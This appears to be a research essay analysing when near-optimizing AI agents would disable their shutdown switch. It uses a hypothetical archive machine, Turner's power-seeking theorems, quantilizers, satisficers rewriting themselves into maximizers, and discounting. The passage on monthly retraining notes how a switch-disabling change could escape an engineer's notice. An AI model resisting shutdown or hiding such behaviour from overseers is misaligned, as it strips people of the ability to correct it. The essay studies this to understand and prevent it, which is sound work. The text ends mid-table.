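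This kind of slack is less reassuring than its size suggests. The machine is still trying to pick the best option, and it complies only if it mistakenly ranks complying above disabling the switch. Once it ranks the two correctly, it disables the switch, even if its other ratings are still poor. As the stakes rise, errors that are a fixed percentage of them grow in proportion to the gap. If the machine checks its estimates more carefully when more is at stake, its errors shrink relative to the gap, as the planning shortfall did.

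### Several utility functions for one agent

The utility function was known in all of these cases. For a real machine, an observer may have to infer it from choices that are only roughly coherent, and several functions can fit such choices.

Research on probabilities has a simple version of the problem. *Measures of incoherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2002) describes a bookmaker who will pay 0.6 for a bet that returns 1 if some event happens, and also 0.6 for a bet that returns 1 if it doesn't. Anyone who sells the bookmaker both bets collects 1.2 and pays back 1, so the bookmaker is certain to lose 0.2. Doubling the bets doubles the loss although the prices haven't changed, so the loss has to be compared with the size of the bets. Dividing it by the total of the two bets, 2, gives a degree of incoherence of 0.1, while dividing it by the larger bet, 1, gives 0.2, so the result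 still depends on the choice of scale.

One can also measure how far the prices are from the nearest coherent ones, an approach that *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions* compares with measuring the losses. But several coherent sets may be equally near. If the event has a probability of 0.6, the first price is exactly right and the second is 0.2 too high. At 0.4 the errors are reversed, and at 0.5 both prices are 0.1 too high. The errors add up to 0.2 in all three cases, but if one squares them before adding, the total is smallest at 0.5. The nearest set therefore depends on how one measures distance.

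The same thing can happen with utilities. Suppose an observer has watched the archive machine leave its switch alone in many jobs where this cost it 0.02. Perhaps the machine cares only about the archive and has a slack of 0.02. Perhaps it has no slack but also assigns some utility to an intact switch. With a finished archive still worth 1, three functions that fit these observations make different predictions for a job in which leaving the switch alone lowers the chance of finishing by 0.2:

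| Utility of an intact switch | Slack | Gap in the jobs observed | Gap in the new job | Lowest acceptable probability of disabling the switch in the new job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two functions differ by only 0.03, but the agent is a near-maximizer of one and an exact maximizer of the other. Mailath and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for games. If no player randomizes and every action is nearly optimal when the player takes it, the players' behavior is exactly optimal in a game with nearly the same payoffs. The same behavior can therefore be described either as slack or as a small extra preference.

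An observer can always find a function that needs no slack by adding a bit of utility for whatever the agent happened to do, but a function made that way predicts nothing new. It's often more sensible to keep the function simple and allow some slack, though the simple function can still be wrong. If the machine does assign a utility of 0.5 to an intact switch, the simplest function in the table wrongly predicts that it will almost certainly resist in the new job. The observer could find this error only by seeing what the machine does when leaving the switch alone means giving up more than 0.02.

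## What a near-maximizer does when either choice is good enough

When the gap is within the slack, the archive machine may leave its switch alone or disable it. Which it does depends on how it picks among acceptable policies.

An agent with slack may find more than one option good enough in almost every decision. This seldom happens to a maximizer, because two options are rarely worth exactly the same.

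### Random choice among acceptable outcomes

An agent might pick at random when either choice is good enough. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) examines how this affects survival in a simplified version of Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost eats him. If he goes right, he can reach an apple or a cherry. One of the three outcomes has utility 10, another 5 and the last 0. The paper's satisficer picks with equal probability among all the outcomes that reach its threshold.

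The claim that satisficers survive "for most permutations of the utility function" refers to the six ways to shuffle these utilities, the same shuffling that Turner and colleagues applied to maximizers. By the theorem, the agent is more likely to survive than to die in at least twice as many arrangements as those in which it is more likely to die, because there are two fruits and only one ghost. Arrangements in which survival and death are equally likely are not counted. The same holds for any other three utilities.

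The table shows what happens at three levels of slack. Survival is forced when death falls outside the slack.

| Slack | Survival forced | Survival likelier | Equally likely | Death likelier | Average chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 0 | 2 of 6 | 2/3 |
| 7 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 10 | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |

The middle row, with a threshold of 3, is the case Turner and Tadepalli print. If the ghost is worth 0, only the two fruits are acceptable, and Pac-Man always survives. If the ghost is worth 5 or 10, it and one fruit are acceptable, and he survives half the time. Turner and Tadepalli claim in their caption that survival is strictly more likely than death in two-thirds of the arrangements, but by their own numbers this is true in only one-third, and the two are equally likely in the rest. The theorem still holds because death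 is never more likely than survival.

As the slack grows, the number of arrangements that guarantee survival falls from four to zero, but the average chance of survival stays the same. Across all the arrangements, every outcome gets every utility equally often, so a rule that depends only on utilities picks each outcome equally often on average. If one of the $N$ outcomes is shutdown, such a rule avoids it with an average probability of $1-1/N$, whether the agent is a maximizer or nearly indifferent.

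That is why Turner and Tadepalli attribute the result to *retargetability* rather than optimality. In the simplest version, a decision procedure is retargetable if a single swap of utilities turns every case where the agent prefers death into one where it prefers to survive. Swapping the ghost's utility with the apple's does this for a maximizer, and also for an agent that seeks the worst outcome, since minimizing a utility function is the same as maximizing its negative. An agent that runs into the ghost whatever its utilities isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

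### What the count depends on

The theorem compares many utility functions, but a similar counting argument applies to a single one. Suppose an agent finds five final outcomes acceptable, and one of them is shutdown. If it picks uniformly at random among the five, it avoids shutdown 80% of the time, even if shutdown is among the best of them.

The 80% depends on how someone divided up the outcomes. If the four outcomes without shutdown differ only in which shelf the machine leaves the scans on, counting them as one outcome would be just as reasonable, and the machine would then avoid shutdown half the time. Turner and Tadepalli's mathematics starts from a given list of outcomes and includes no method for drawing up that list.

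The theorem also requires the larger set of options to contain *copies* of the smaller one, meaning that swapping outcomes turns the options in the smaller set into options in the larger. Suppose shutdown leads for certain to outcome 1, while staying on offers two gambles between outcomes 2 and 3, one with odds of 70 to 30 and the other with the reverse. Two of the three outcomes have utility 1 and the third has utility 0. If outcome 1 has utility 1, shutdown is worth 1 and the better gamble only 0.7. A maximizer therefore accepts shutdown in two of the three possible arrangements, even though staying on has twice as many options.

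The archive machine falls outside the theorem for a similar reason. Its two policies mix the same two outcomes, finished and unfinished, in slightly different proportions. Swapping the utilities of those outcomes gives a machine that assigns more utility to an unfinished archive, so leaving the switch alone becomes the better policy. If the original machine flips a coin between its two policies, it disables the switch half the time, and the theorem doesn't imply a higher rate.

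Even where the theorem applies, it counts every permutation of utilities equally. Turner (2022) acknowledges in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that people may be more likely to specify some permutations than others. A company that builds an archive machine doesn't choose the machine's utility function at random, so a result that holds for most permutations need not hold for most machines.

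### A threshold that moves with the best option

Turner and Tadepalli's satisficer has a fixed threshold, while a near-maximizer's threshold, $V^*-\varepsilon$, moves with the best attainable value. This makes no difference in Pac-Man, where the best outcome is worth 10 in every arrangement, so a slack of $\varepsilon=7$ always gives a threshold of 3.

When options are gambles, shuffling the utilities can change the best attainable value. But Turner and Tadepalli prove a more general theorem for any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available options. Picking at random among options within $\varepsilon$ of the best is such a rule. The swaps in the proof exchange options that the agent already has, so the full list of expected utilities and its maximum stay the same. The theorem therefore applies to near-maximizers, as long as $\varepsilon$ depends only on that list.

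Slack measured as a share of the improvement over doing nothing breaks this condition, because it singles out one option by name. Let being eaten count as doing nothing, and suppose Pac-Man tolerates losing the entire improvement, so that he accepts anything at least as good as being eaten. If the ghost is worth 10, it is the only acceptable outcome. At 5 he flips a coin, and at 0 he picks among all three. His average chance of survival is

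$$\frac{1}{3}\left(0+\frac12+\frac23\right)\approx 0.39,$$

well below the usual two-thirds. A tolerance of 100% is extreme, and at 50% the two-to-one ratio returns. Still, an agent can escape the theorem just by measuring its slack differently.

Turner's thesis also extends the earlier theorems about optimal policies directly to near-optimal ones. It shows that a tendency among optimal policies survives for some positive slack, but Turner warns that this slack may be extremely small, so the result doesn't seem very practical. At the other extreme, a slack as wide as the whole range of rewards makes every policy acceptable. Turner adds that these theorems concern only whether acceptable policies that seek power exist. They don't establish how often an agent permitted to follow any acceptable policy would seek power, and a tie-breaking rule, for example, could make it do so less often.

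### Random actions and random destinations

An agent that picks a final outcome at random behaves very differently from one that picks each action at random. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game full of deadly traps. On the first screen the player can move up, down, left or right, or jump. Suppose the only way to survive is to climb down the ladder. An agent that presses a random button then survives one time in five. But if nearly all the final screens it could reach require it to be alive, an agent that picks one of those screens at random and works out how to get there will nearly always climb down.

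Most acts of resistance that are complicated require the second kind of agent, which chooses at random among whole plans rather than single moves. If disabling the archive machine's switch takes ten correct steps, with four possible moves at each, a machine that moves at random will succeed about once in a million tries. A machine that chooses at random between two finished plans, one of which disables the switch, will disable it half the time.

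Turner and Tadepalli expect better algorithms to be more like the second agent. DQN, an early deep learning algorithm for Atari games, never learned to leave the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, so no choice of rewards could steer it elsewhere. Rewards probably could steer Go-Explore, a later algorithm built to explore. They speculate that more impressive algorithms are more retargetable, which is plausible because people want algorithms they can point at new tasks.

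Choosing each action at random isn't always safer than choosing a whole plan at random, though. Suppose the archive machine can disable the switch in one step on any of five mornings, and flips a coin each morning to decide. The probability that it has disabled the switch by Friday is $1-(1/2)^5$, or about 97%. If it had instead picked at random on Monday among six plans, one for each morning and one for never, the probability would have been about 83%. Repeated random choice favors irreversible actions because the machine only has to choose to disable the switch once, but has to choose to leave it alone every morning.

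### Least effort and defaults

A lazy machine might take whichever acceptable policy needs the least work. Leaving a switch alone takes no work, and gathering resources usually takes a lot, so the easiest policy tends to be compliance. That result is accidental, though. If shutting down properly means saving the scans, writing a handover note and waiting for a signature, ignoring the request may take less work.

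A more direct rule is to comply whenever complying is acceptable. The threshold result then predicts the machine's behavior as well as its limits, because the machine takes the instrumental action only when complying is unacceptable. If being eaten is the default in Pac-Man and the slack is 7, being eaten is acceptable in four of the six arrangements, so the average chance of survival falls from two-thirds to one-third. Turner and Tadepalli's general theorem doesn't cover this rule, since the rule depends on which option is the default as well as how much each is worth.

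The default also has to cover copying and any other substitute for disabling the switch, or the machine will choose among those in some other way.

Designers can also make the agent aim at a particular value. *Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs* studies algorithms that try to make a variable's expected value equal a given target. If the archive machine's target is 0.97, it can meet that target in two ways. It can leave the switch alone, or it can disable the switch, which raises its chance of finishing to 0.99, and then abandon about 2% of its jobs on purpose. The target therefore doesn't determine which policy the machine follows either.

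### Choice that becomes more likely as the gap grows

None of these rules makes the machine more likely to disable the switch as the gap grows within the slack. A softmax rule does. The agent chooses each option with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta V}$, where $V$ is the option's value and $\beta$ measures how strongly the agent responds to differences in value. With only two options, the probability that it takes the better one depends on the gap alone:

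$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\Delta}}.$$

At $\beta=0$ the agent is equally likely to choose either option, and as $\beta$ grows it behaves more like a maximizer. The table gives the probability that the archive machine disables the switch.

| Gap $\Delta$ | $\beta=10$ | $\beta=200$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.005 | 0.512 | 0.731 |
| 0.02 | 0.550 | 0.982 |
| 0.2 | 0.881 | more than 0.999 |

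This rule has no threshold at which behavior suddenly changes, but it still produces a near-maximizer. The agent fails to take the better option with probability $1-p$ and loses $\Delta$ each time, so its expected shortfall is

$$(1-p)\Delta=\frac{\Delta}{1+e^{\beta\Delta}}.$$

Choosing the worse option loses little when the gap is small, and the agent rarely chooses it when the gap is large. The expected shortfall peaks at roughly $0.28/\beta$, when $\beta\Delta$ is about 1.28. In a choice between two options, a softmax agent therefore needs a slack of at most 0.028 if $\beta=10$ and 0.0014 if $\beta=200$. Disabling the switch is worth only 0.02 more than leaving it alone, so the agent with $\beta=10$ could always leave it alone and stay within its slack, but under the softmax rule it disables the switch 55% of the time.

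The number of options matters here too. Suppose the machine has four equally good ways of disabling the switch and one way of complying. At $\beta=10$ it disables the switch with probability $4/(4+e^{-0.2})$, or about 0.83. Most of the rise from 0.55 comes from having more ways to disable the switch. The same caution about shelves applies.

Turner and Tadepalli prove that softmax choice has the same tendency across permutations as maximizing. In their Pac-Man example with $\beta=1$, the agent has a more than 99% chance of taking the outcome worth 10, so it behaves almost exactly like a maximizer. That $\beta$ is high when outcome values run from 0 to 10, but on the archive's scale from 0 to 1 it would leave the odds close to even.

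### Quantilizers cut by rank

Under other rules, the choice depends only on how the options rank, not on the size of the gap. An agent with limited time might draw a few plans at random and take the best. If one plan in ten disables the switch, and those plans are all better than the rest, an agent that draws five plans disables the switch 41% of the time. With twenty draws, this rises to 88%. These figures are the same whether the advantage of disabling the switch is 0.5 or a millionth.

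Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a more careful rule of this kind, the quantilizer. The abstract in MIRI's *New paper* (2015) motivates it with the example of a maximizer that has to make money on the stock market and does so without regard to whether it crashes the market. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as the actions people usually take in its position. It ranks those actions by expected utility and picks randomly from the top fraction $q$, in proportion to how common they are in the base distribution. No action can become more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was in the base distribution.

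Suppose one in 1,000 of the plans people would follow disables the switch. A quantilizer that chooses from the top 10% disables it with probability at most 1%, however much it would gain. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten one. A random pick is very likely safe, but a hard search for an extreme apple could find the rotten one. The value gap gives no such protection. If disabling the switch were worth 0.99 and every other plan 0.39, the quantilizer would still comply 99% of the time, but it would fall short of the best plan by about 0.59 on average, too much to be a near-maximizer in any useful sense.

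Selecting plans by rank can also exclude compliant ones. Suppose 20% of the base plans disable the switch, and each is better than every compliant plan by a millionth. The top 10% then contains only plans that disable the switch. A near-maximizer with a slack of 0.001 could still leave the switch alone, because a millionth is within its slack.

The protection therefore comes from the base distribution. Turner and Tadepalli show that a quantilizer with a *uniform* base distribution over its options has the same tendency as a satisficer. *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from.

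People can also make a quantilizer more likely to resist shutdown by redrawing whenever its plan fails. Suppose that of 1,000 base plans, only ten finish the archive, and one of those disables the switch. The top 10% holds 100 plans, including all ten, so a single draw disables the switch with probability 1%. If the supervisor discards every failure and draws again until the archive is finished, the probability rises to 10%.

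*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) doubts that making agents optimize less strongly is worthwhile. It grants the intuition that finding ways to cheat takes more optimization than doing the job, but argues that optimizing less would restrict the agent's planning everywhere and hurt performance too much. This objection applies to a quantilizer, but less to a machine that defaults to compliance, which can work as well as it can and give up 0.02 only at the switch.

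### Could a satisficer turn itself into a maximizer?

One acceptable action, becoming a maximizer, would remove the slack. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, considers a satisficer with a target of 9 expected paperclips, which it meets once it is 90% sure of having made ten. If the agent can rewrite itself, it can easily reach any achievable target by turning itself into a maximizer, which gets at least as much expected utility as a satisficer would, and letting the maximizer find the strategy. Armstrong concludes that a satisficer is as likely to be dangerous as a maximizer unless someone has programmed it very carefully not to do anything of this kind.

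Readers objected that a satisficer already meeting its target has no reason to change. Armstrong answered that becoming a maximizer would meet the target, while staying a satisficer might not. Both points are correct. A satisficer is always permitted to rewrite itself as a maximizer if the rewrite works and has no side effects, but it is forced to do so only if it can't reach its target otherwise.

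A reader called BruceyB gave an example in which a satisficer seems forced to rewrite itself as a maximizer. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, appears on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, which she can turn down to receive 10 instead. Sally knows she would accept the 9 because it is good enough, so her expected total is $(8+9)/2=8.5$, which is below her target. If she rewrote herself as a maximizer, she would hold out for 10, and her expected total would be $(8+10)/2=9$, which meets it.

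Another reader pointed out that Sally could instead choose a whole strategy before the toss. If she commits to refusing the 9, she also expects 9 and doesn't need to rewrite anything. Her trouble comes from judging each choice anew when she reaches it.

The example also sets Sally's target at 9, the best attainable value, so before the toss she has to do exactly as well as a maximizer. With a target of 8.5, she could have stayed as she was. BruceyB's case is sound, but it shows only that a satisficer has to behave like a maximizer when its target is the best value it can reach.

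A rewrite may also have drawbacks that Armstrong's inequality leaves out. Armstrong sets aside the case in which other agents penalize maximizers. One reader thought a satisficer might avoid trying to take over the world because the attempt would provoke opposition and could fail, while modest demands might reach the target more reliably. Another reader worried that the agent might instead stay a satisficer but build a maximizer to do the work, and that the maximizer would carry on after the target had been met.

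How much this matters depends on the selection rule. A machine that leaves its own code alone by default won't rewrite itself unless it has to. Armstrong's argument is much stronger for a machine that picks the option requiring the least effort, because the rewrite may be simpler than the strategy it replaces. A rewrite also tends to be permanent, like a disabled switch. If a satisficer has a 1% chance of choosing the rewrite on each job, it has a 63% chance of becoming a maximizer within 100 jobs. After that, any positive value gap is enough to make it resist shutdown or acquire resources.

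### Flat payoffs in economics

Economists have long known that very different behavior can be almost equally good. Take a shop that sells $100-p$ items at a price of $p$ dollars and has no costs. Its profit, $p(100-p)$, peaks at $2,500 when the price is $50. At $55 it earns $2,475. A price 10% too high loses 1% of the profit, and halving the error cuts the loss to a quarter, because profit is flat near its peak. An owner willing to lose up to 1% of the maximum profit might charge anything from $45 to $55.

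Akerlof and Yellen (1985) argue in *Can Small Deviations from Rationality Make Significant Differences to Economic Equilibria?* that a person who strays slightly from the best choice loses very little, but the effect on the economy can be much larger than that loss. In the shop, customers buy 10% fewer items at $55 than at $50, although the owner hardly notices the difference in profit.

In *Theory and Misbehavior of First-Price Auctions*, Harrison (1989) applied the idea to auction experiments. In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays what they bid. People in the laboratory tended to bid more than the standard theory predicted. Harrison argued that researchers should measure how much money people lost by departing from the predicted bid, instead of how far their bids were from it.

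Suppose you value an item at $8, and your single rival is equally likely to bid any amount up to $5. Your best bid is $4, which wins 80% of the time and makes a profit of $4, for an average of $3.20. Bidding $4.80 is 20% too high, but it still earns $3.07 on average, only 13 cents less. Few people would think hard to save 13 cents. Flat payoffs don't explain why bidders usually erred upward instead of downward, which depends on something about the bidders themselves.

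Cochrane (1989) made the same kind of calculation for household spending in *The Sensitivity of Tests of the Intertemporal Allocation of Consumption to Near-Rational Alternatives*. Statistical tests had rejected the theory that people spread their spending optimally over time. Cochrane found that consumers could depart from the theory by enough to fail such tests while losing very little. An economist who knew only that a household was close to its best attainable value couldn't have predicted its spending as precisely as the tests required.

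All three cases involve choices that vary smoothly, like a price or a bid. Disabling a switch is usually all or nothing, so the value gap between disabling it and leaving it alone doesn't have to be small, and economics gives no reason to assume that it is.

### Small action gaps in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has an all-or-nothing version of this idea. An agent's action gap in a given state is the difference in value between its best action and its second best. If each of its value estimates is off by less than half the gap, it still picks the best action. Farahmand (2011), in *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, used this to explain why agents can perform well with rather poor estimates. Errors change the agent's choice mostly in states where the gap is small, and a wrong choice in those states loses little value.

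Agents that decide many times a second have small value gaps because a wrong move loses little if they can correct it a moment later. Bellemare and colleagues (2016), in *Increasing the Action Gap*, changed the learning rule so that agents would estimate larger gaps between good and bad actions. This made the agents' choices less sensitive to small errors and improved their play on Atari games.

In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul and colleagues (2022) observed how unstable such choices can be. In a typical set-up, with DQN learning Atari games, the agent's highest-rated action changed in a large fraction of states within a few updates. Agents don't gain or lose skill nearly that fast, so many of these changes probably made little difference to the score. Some may have been real improvements or mistakes, since the agents were still learning.

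These agents are simple by current standards, but the mechanism doesn't depend on that. Rating errors of up to 0.015 were enough to make the archive machine misjudge which option was better. If its engineers retrain it every month, it may rate leaving the switch alone higher one month and disabling it higher the next. Its chance of finishing the archive would change by only two percentage points, so an engineer who watched only that figure could easily miss that the machine had started to disable its switch.

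## How the time horizon changes the gap

The archive machine's job ends on Friday, so it would lose at most a few days of work if it were shut down. A machine that scans new documents as they arrive has no end date and could keep earning reward for years. How much it loses by accepting shutdown depends on how much weight it gives to those years.

Suppose this machine earns a reward of 1 at every step while it runs and nothing once it is off. If it complies, its supervisor shuts it down for good after $T$ steps. If it resists, which for now costs nothing and always works, it runs forever. With a discount factor of $\gamma$, running forever is worth $1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots=1/(1-\gamma)$. The compliant machine gets only the first $T$ terms, and the value gap is the rest:

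$$\Delta=\gamma^T+\gamma^{T+1}+\dots=\frac{\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}.$$

The gap is therefore a share $\gamma^T$ of the best attainable value. For a shutdown after 100 steps, patience makes an enormous difference:

| Discount factor $\gamma$ | Best attainable value | Gap | Gap as a share of the best value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.00027 | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 36.6 | 37% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 905 | 90% |

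In the middle row, a machine with a slack of 1 has to resist with probability at least 0.97. A machine that tolerates losing 40% of the best value has a slack of 40, so it can comply, even though the two machines are equally patient. At $\gamma=0.999$, the second machine's slack grows to 400, but the gap grows to 905, so it has to resist more than half the time.

These gaps apply at the start. Discounting makes a distant shutdown almost irrelevant, but at the moment of choice the machine stands to lose the full $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is everything it could still have earned. Even with $\gamma=0.9$, a fresh slack of 1 at every step no longer covers the loss from shutdown once the shutdown is 21 steps away.

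The gap can be much larger when the shutdown date is unknown. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, assumes that the operators shut the machine down with a fixed probability $p$ at each step, which makes compliance worth $1/(1-\gamma(1-p))$. With $p=0.01$, the compliant machine runs for 100 steps on average, as before. But at $\gamma=0.9$ the gap is 0.83, about 3,000 times as large as with a fixed date, because the shutdown could come at any moment. At $\gamma=0.999$ the gap is 909, close to the 905 for a fixed date.

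In Saklakov's version, resisting also uses up one step in which the machine gets no reward. If that is the only drawback and $p=0.01$, resisting is worthwhile only when $\gamma$ is above about 0.91. With a slack of 1, the machine has to resist only when $\gamma$ is above about 0.94.

### Slack that grows with the horizon

A patient machine may have more slack as well. By the performance difference lemma, a tolerance of $\delta$ per step adds up to as much as $\delta/(1-\gamma)$ over an endless task. The gap has the same denominator, so if the machine can spend its whole allowance on one shutdown, it has to resist only when

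$$\gamma^T>\delta.$$

In this model, a tolerance of 0.4 per step is the same as a tolerance of 40% of the best value. If $T$ stays at 100, $\gamma^T$ approaches 1 as patience increases, so any tolerance below 1 per step eventually falls short. But if the shutdown date moves back in proportion to the horizon, the share of the best value lost to shutdown hardly changes. It is about 37% both for $\gamma=0.99$ and $T=100$ and for $\gamma=0.999$ and $T=1{,}000$. A machine that tolerates a 40% loss can accept both shutdowns, while a machine with a total slack of 1 can accept neither. Whether a machine with a long horizon can accept shutdown therefore depends on how its slack grows with the horizon.

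Errors in estimating value can also add up over a long horizon. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, consider an agent that always takes the action that looks best by its own estimates. If its estimate of every state's value is within $e$ of the truth, it falls short of the best attainable value by at most

$$\frac{2\gamma e}{1-\gamma}.$$

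To prove this, they take the state where the agent's total loss $L$ is largest. The action the agent chose there looked at least as good as the best one, and errors in estimating the next state's value can hide a difference of at most $2\gamma e$. From the next state on, the agent loses at most $L$ again, discounted by $\gamma$. So $L\le 2\gamma e+\gamma L$, which rearranges to the bound. They interpret the bound as a loss of about twice the estimation error at each step.

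At $\gamma=0.99$, errors of 0.2 give a bound of 39.6, which is more than the gap of 36.6. The bound is this large because it allows for a new mistake at every step. If the machine has to decide once and for all whether to accept the shutdown after 100 steps, it compares a value of 100 with one of 63.4. Errors of 0.2 can't reverse that ranking, so they can't make it accept the shutdown.

Such mistakes matter more when the risk is spread out. If the chance of shutdown is only 0.001 per step, leaving the switch alone for one more step loses about $0.99\times0.001\times100\approx0.1$, and errors of 0.06 are enough to make waiting look better than disabling the switch now. The machine could make this mistake at every step and never disable the switch, losing about 9 in total.

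### Moves that an agent can undo

Shutdown is permanent in this model, but many setbacks aren't. Turner and colleagues have a result about such cases, stated in terms of a quantity they call POWER. The POWER of a state $s$ is roughly the reward per step that an agent can get from there on, averaged over many possible goals:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\left[V_R^*(s)-R(s)\right].$$

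$R$ is a reward function drawn from some distribution, and $V_R^*(s)$ is the best value attainable from $s$ under it. The formula leaves out the reward $R(s)$ because the agent gets that just for being in $s$. The factor in front turns the discounted total into a per-step value.

Suppose all rewards lie between $b$ and $c$, and the agent can move from either of two states to the other in one step with certainty. By their Proposition 5.5, the POWER of the two states then differs by at most $(c-b)(1-\gamma)$.

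A similar bound holds for a single goal. An agent in the worse state $s'$ can collect the reward there, move to the better state $s$ and carry on as well as possible, so $V^*(s')\ge R(s')+\gamma V^*(s)$. Therefore

$$V^*(s)-V^*(s')\le(1-\gamma)V^*(s)-R(s')\le c-b.$$

The last step uses the upper bound of $c/(1-\gamma)$ on the value of any state. However patient the agent is, a mistake it can undo reduces value by at most $c-b$, the difference between the best and worst rewards for one step. Multiplying by $1-\gamma$ converts this to a per-step loss of at most $(c-b)(1-\gamma)$, which shrinks toward zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Applying the same reasoning to the formula for POWER and averaging over goals gives the proposition.

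Permanent shutdown is different because the agent can't go back. If it is shut down immediately, it loses 1 per step, however patient it is. If it is shut down after $T$ steps, it loses $\gamma^T$ per step, which rises with patience.

If the supervisor turns the machine off now and restarts it 100 steps later, the machine loses a share $1-\gamma^{100}$ of its best value. This share is 63% at $\gamma=0.99$, 9.5% at $\gamma=0.999$ and 1% at $\gamma=0.9999$. A very patient machine can therefore accept a long pause with little slack, if it expects the restart. At $\gamma=0.999$, the machine loses 95 of a best value of 1000 during the pause, and a 5% chance that the supervisor never restarts it raises the expected loss to 140.

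The bound applies to a single wrong action, not to a rule against ever taking an action. For example, an agent might move between two connected rooms, one with a reward of 1 per step and the other with none. It loses 1 by spending one step in the wrong room, but $1/(1-\gamma)$ by never entering the right one, even though it could enter at any step. A compliant policy never takes the instrumental action, so the gap can be large even when the action is easy to undo.

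### Agents that don't discount

With no discounting, the total reward from an endless task can be infinite, so Turner and colleagues compare policies by their long-run average reward. Their main theorem compares sets of patterns an agent can settle into, where each pattern is described by how often the agent visits each state. If one set contains a copy of another, and certain conditions on how the patterns overlap are met, at least as many permutations of any goal favor the larger set as favor the smaller one.

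Agents that maximize average reward therefore tend not to stay forever in any particular state. They may still pass through it, as a robot might idle in the middle of a room and then leave. But an agent can't leave a terminal state such as shutdown, so these agents tend not to enter it.

Saklakov cites this work as showing that "almost all" reward functions favor avoiding shutdown, but the theorem guarantees only that at least as many permutations favor avoiding it as accepting it. Thorstad adds in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that knowing what happens under most permutations of a goal doesn't reveal much about how an agent with a particular goal will behave.

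The theorem also counts goals without measuring the value gaps. In the earlier example with final states worth 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, accepting shutdown loses at most 0.02 per step. The discounted total is at most about 2 at $\gamma=0.99$ and 20 at $\gamma=0.999$. A total slack of 5 allows the first loss but not the second, while a tolerance of 0.05 per step allows both. In every case, four of the six arrangements favor avoiding shutdown.

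The theorem also does not determine when an agent will resist, because a million steps of compliance do not change a long-run average, as long as nobody shuts the agent down during those steps.

A later theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramár does use discounting. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) explains that they take any reward function that makes shutdown the best choice and swap the rewards for shutdown and for a state the agent can keep returning to. After the swap, shutdown is no longer the best choice if the discount factor $\gamma$ is high enough.

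To predict behavior from this, they assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any of the reward functions that fit its training. Thorstad finds this implausible, because a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is also unlikely to steal an albino snake. Even with this assumption, the theorem doesn't determine how much an agent would lose by accepting shutdown.

### What a patient agent will give up

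Thornley (2024) proves in *The shutdown problem* that more patient agents will give up more to influence whether someone shuts them down. The theorem covers agents that can rank any two options, have transitive preferences, and rank a pair of options the same way whatever else is available. It also assumes they care only about how well they achieve their goals at each step and when the shutdown occurs.

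Suppose such an agent would accept a small loss now for a large enough gain later. If it likes continuing at least as much as shutting down, it must prefer continuing with that trade to shutting down, so it will accept the loss to prevent the shutdown. If it prefers to shut down, then by similar reasoning it will accept a loss to cause the shutdown.

Thornley's example is an agent that discovers facts. Anyone who wants a useful agent will want it to prefer discovering 101 facts at the second step to discovering 50 at the first. But if running for an extra step without discovering anything makes no difference to the agent, that preference means it will also give up 50 facts to prevent a shutdown at the second step so that it can discover 101.

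In the discounted model, an agent is patient enough to prefer preventing the shutdown when $\gamma$ is above 50/101 (about 0.495). The theorem is about preferences, so it determines behavior only for maximizers. At $\gamma=0.6$, preventing the shutdown is worth 60.6 and accepting it is worth 50, so an agent with a slack of 10.6 could accept. At $\gamma=0.9$, it would need a slack of 40.9.

Thornley thinks training agents to be impatient is a promising remedy, but warns that less patient agents are generally less useful. Singh and Yee had noticed a related problem. If an agent's only objective is to reach a goal, and it discounts heavily, a policy that never reaches it can be worth almost as much as one that does. With $\gamma=0.9$, a reward of 1 for finishing a job in 100 steps is worth only about 0.00003 at the start. A slack of 0.01 would therefore let the agent skip the job as well as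 accept the shutdown.

Cullen and colleagues try to avoid this by training agents to choose at random between shorter and longer runs and to do as well as they can in each. Thorstad illustrates the drawback with a game in which an agent can press a button to play for longer and collect a second coin. An ordinary agent presses it, but an agent trained this way does so only about half the time, so its expected total is about half a coin below that of the best policy. Thorstad points out that this gap has no limit, since the longer game could contain any number of coins.

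Thorstad also objects that Thornley's results leave out what an agent might learn from being asked to shut down. Suppose a machine with $\gamma=0.99$ expects to gain 100 by continuing. If it concludes from a request to stop that continuing carries a 10% risk of a disaster worth −1,000 by its own goals, continuing is worth $0.9\times100-0.1\times1{,}000=-10$, and even a maximizer will accept the shutdown. At $\gamma=0.999$ the expected gain is 1,000 and the same calculation gives 800, so a more patient machine needs a stronger warning. The argument also requires the machine to care about whatever worries its supervisor, and a machine that counts only its own scanning would ignore most such warnings.

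### Growth and deadlines

Resources matter more to a patient agent if they compound. Suppose the scanning machine can acquire equipment at the start that makes its reward grow by 1% per step. If it gives up no reward to get the equipment, its total becomes $1/(1-1.01\gamma)$, so the growth has the same effect as multiplying the discount factor by 1.01.

| Discount factor $\gamma$ | Value without growth | Value with growth | Gap for acquiring the equipment |
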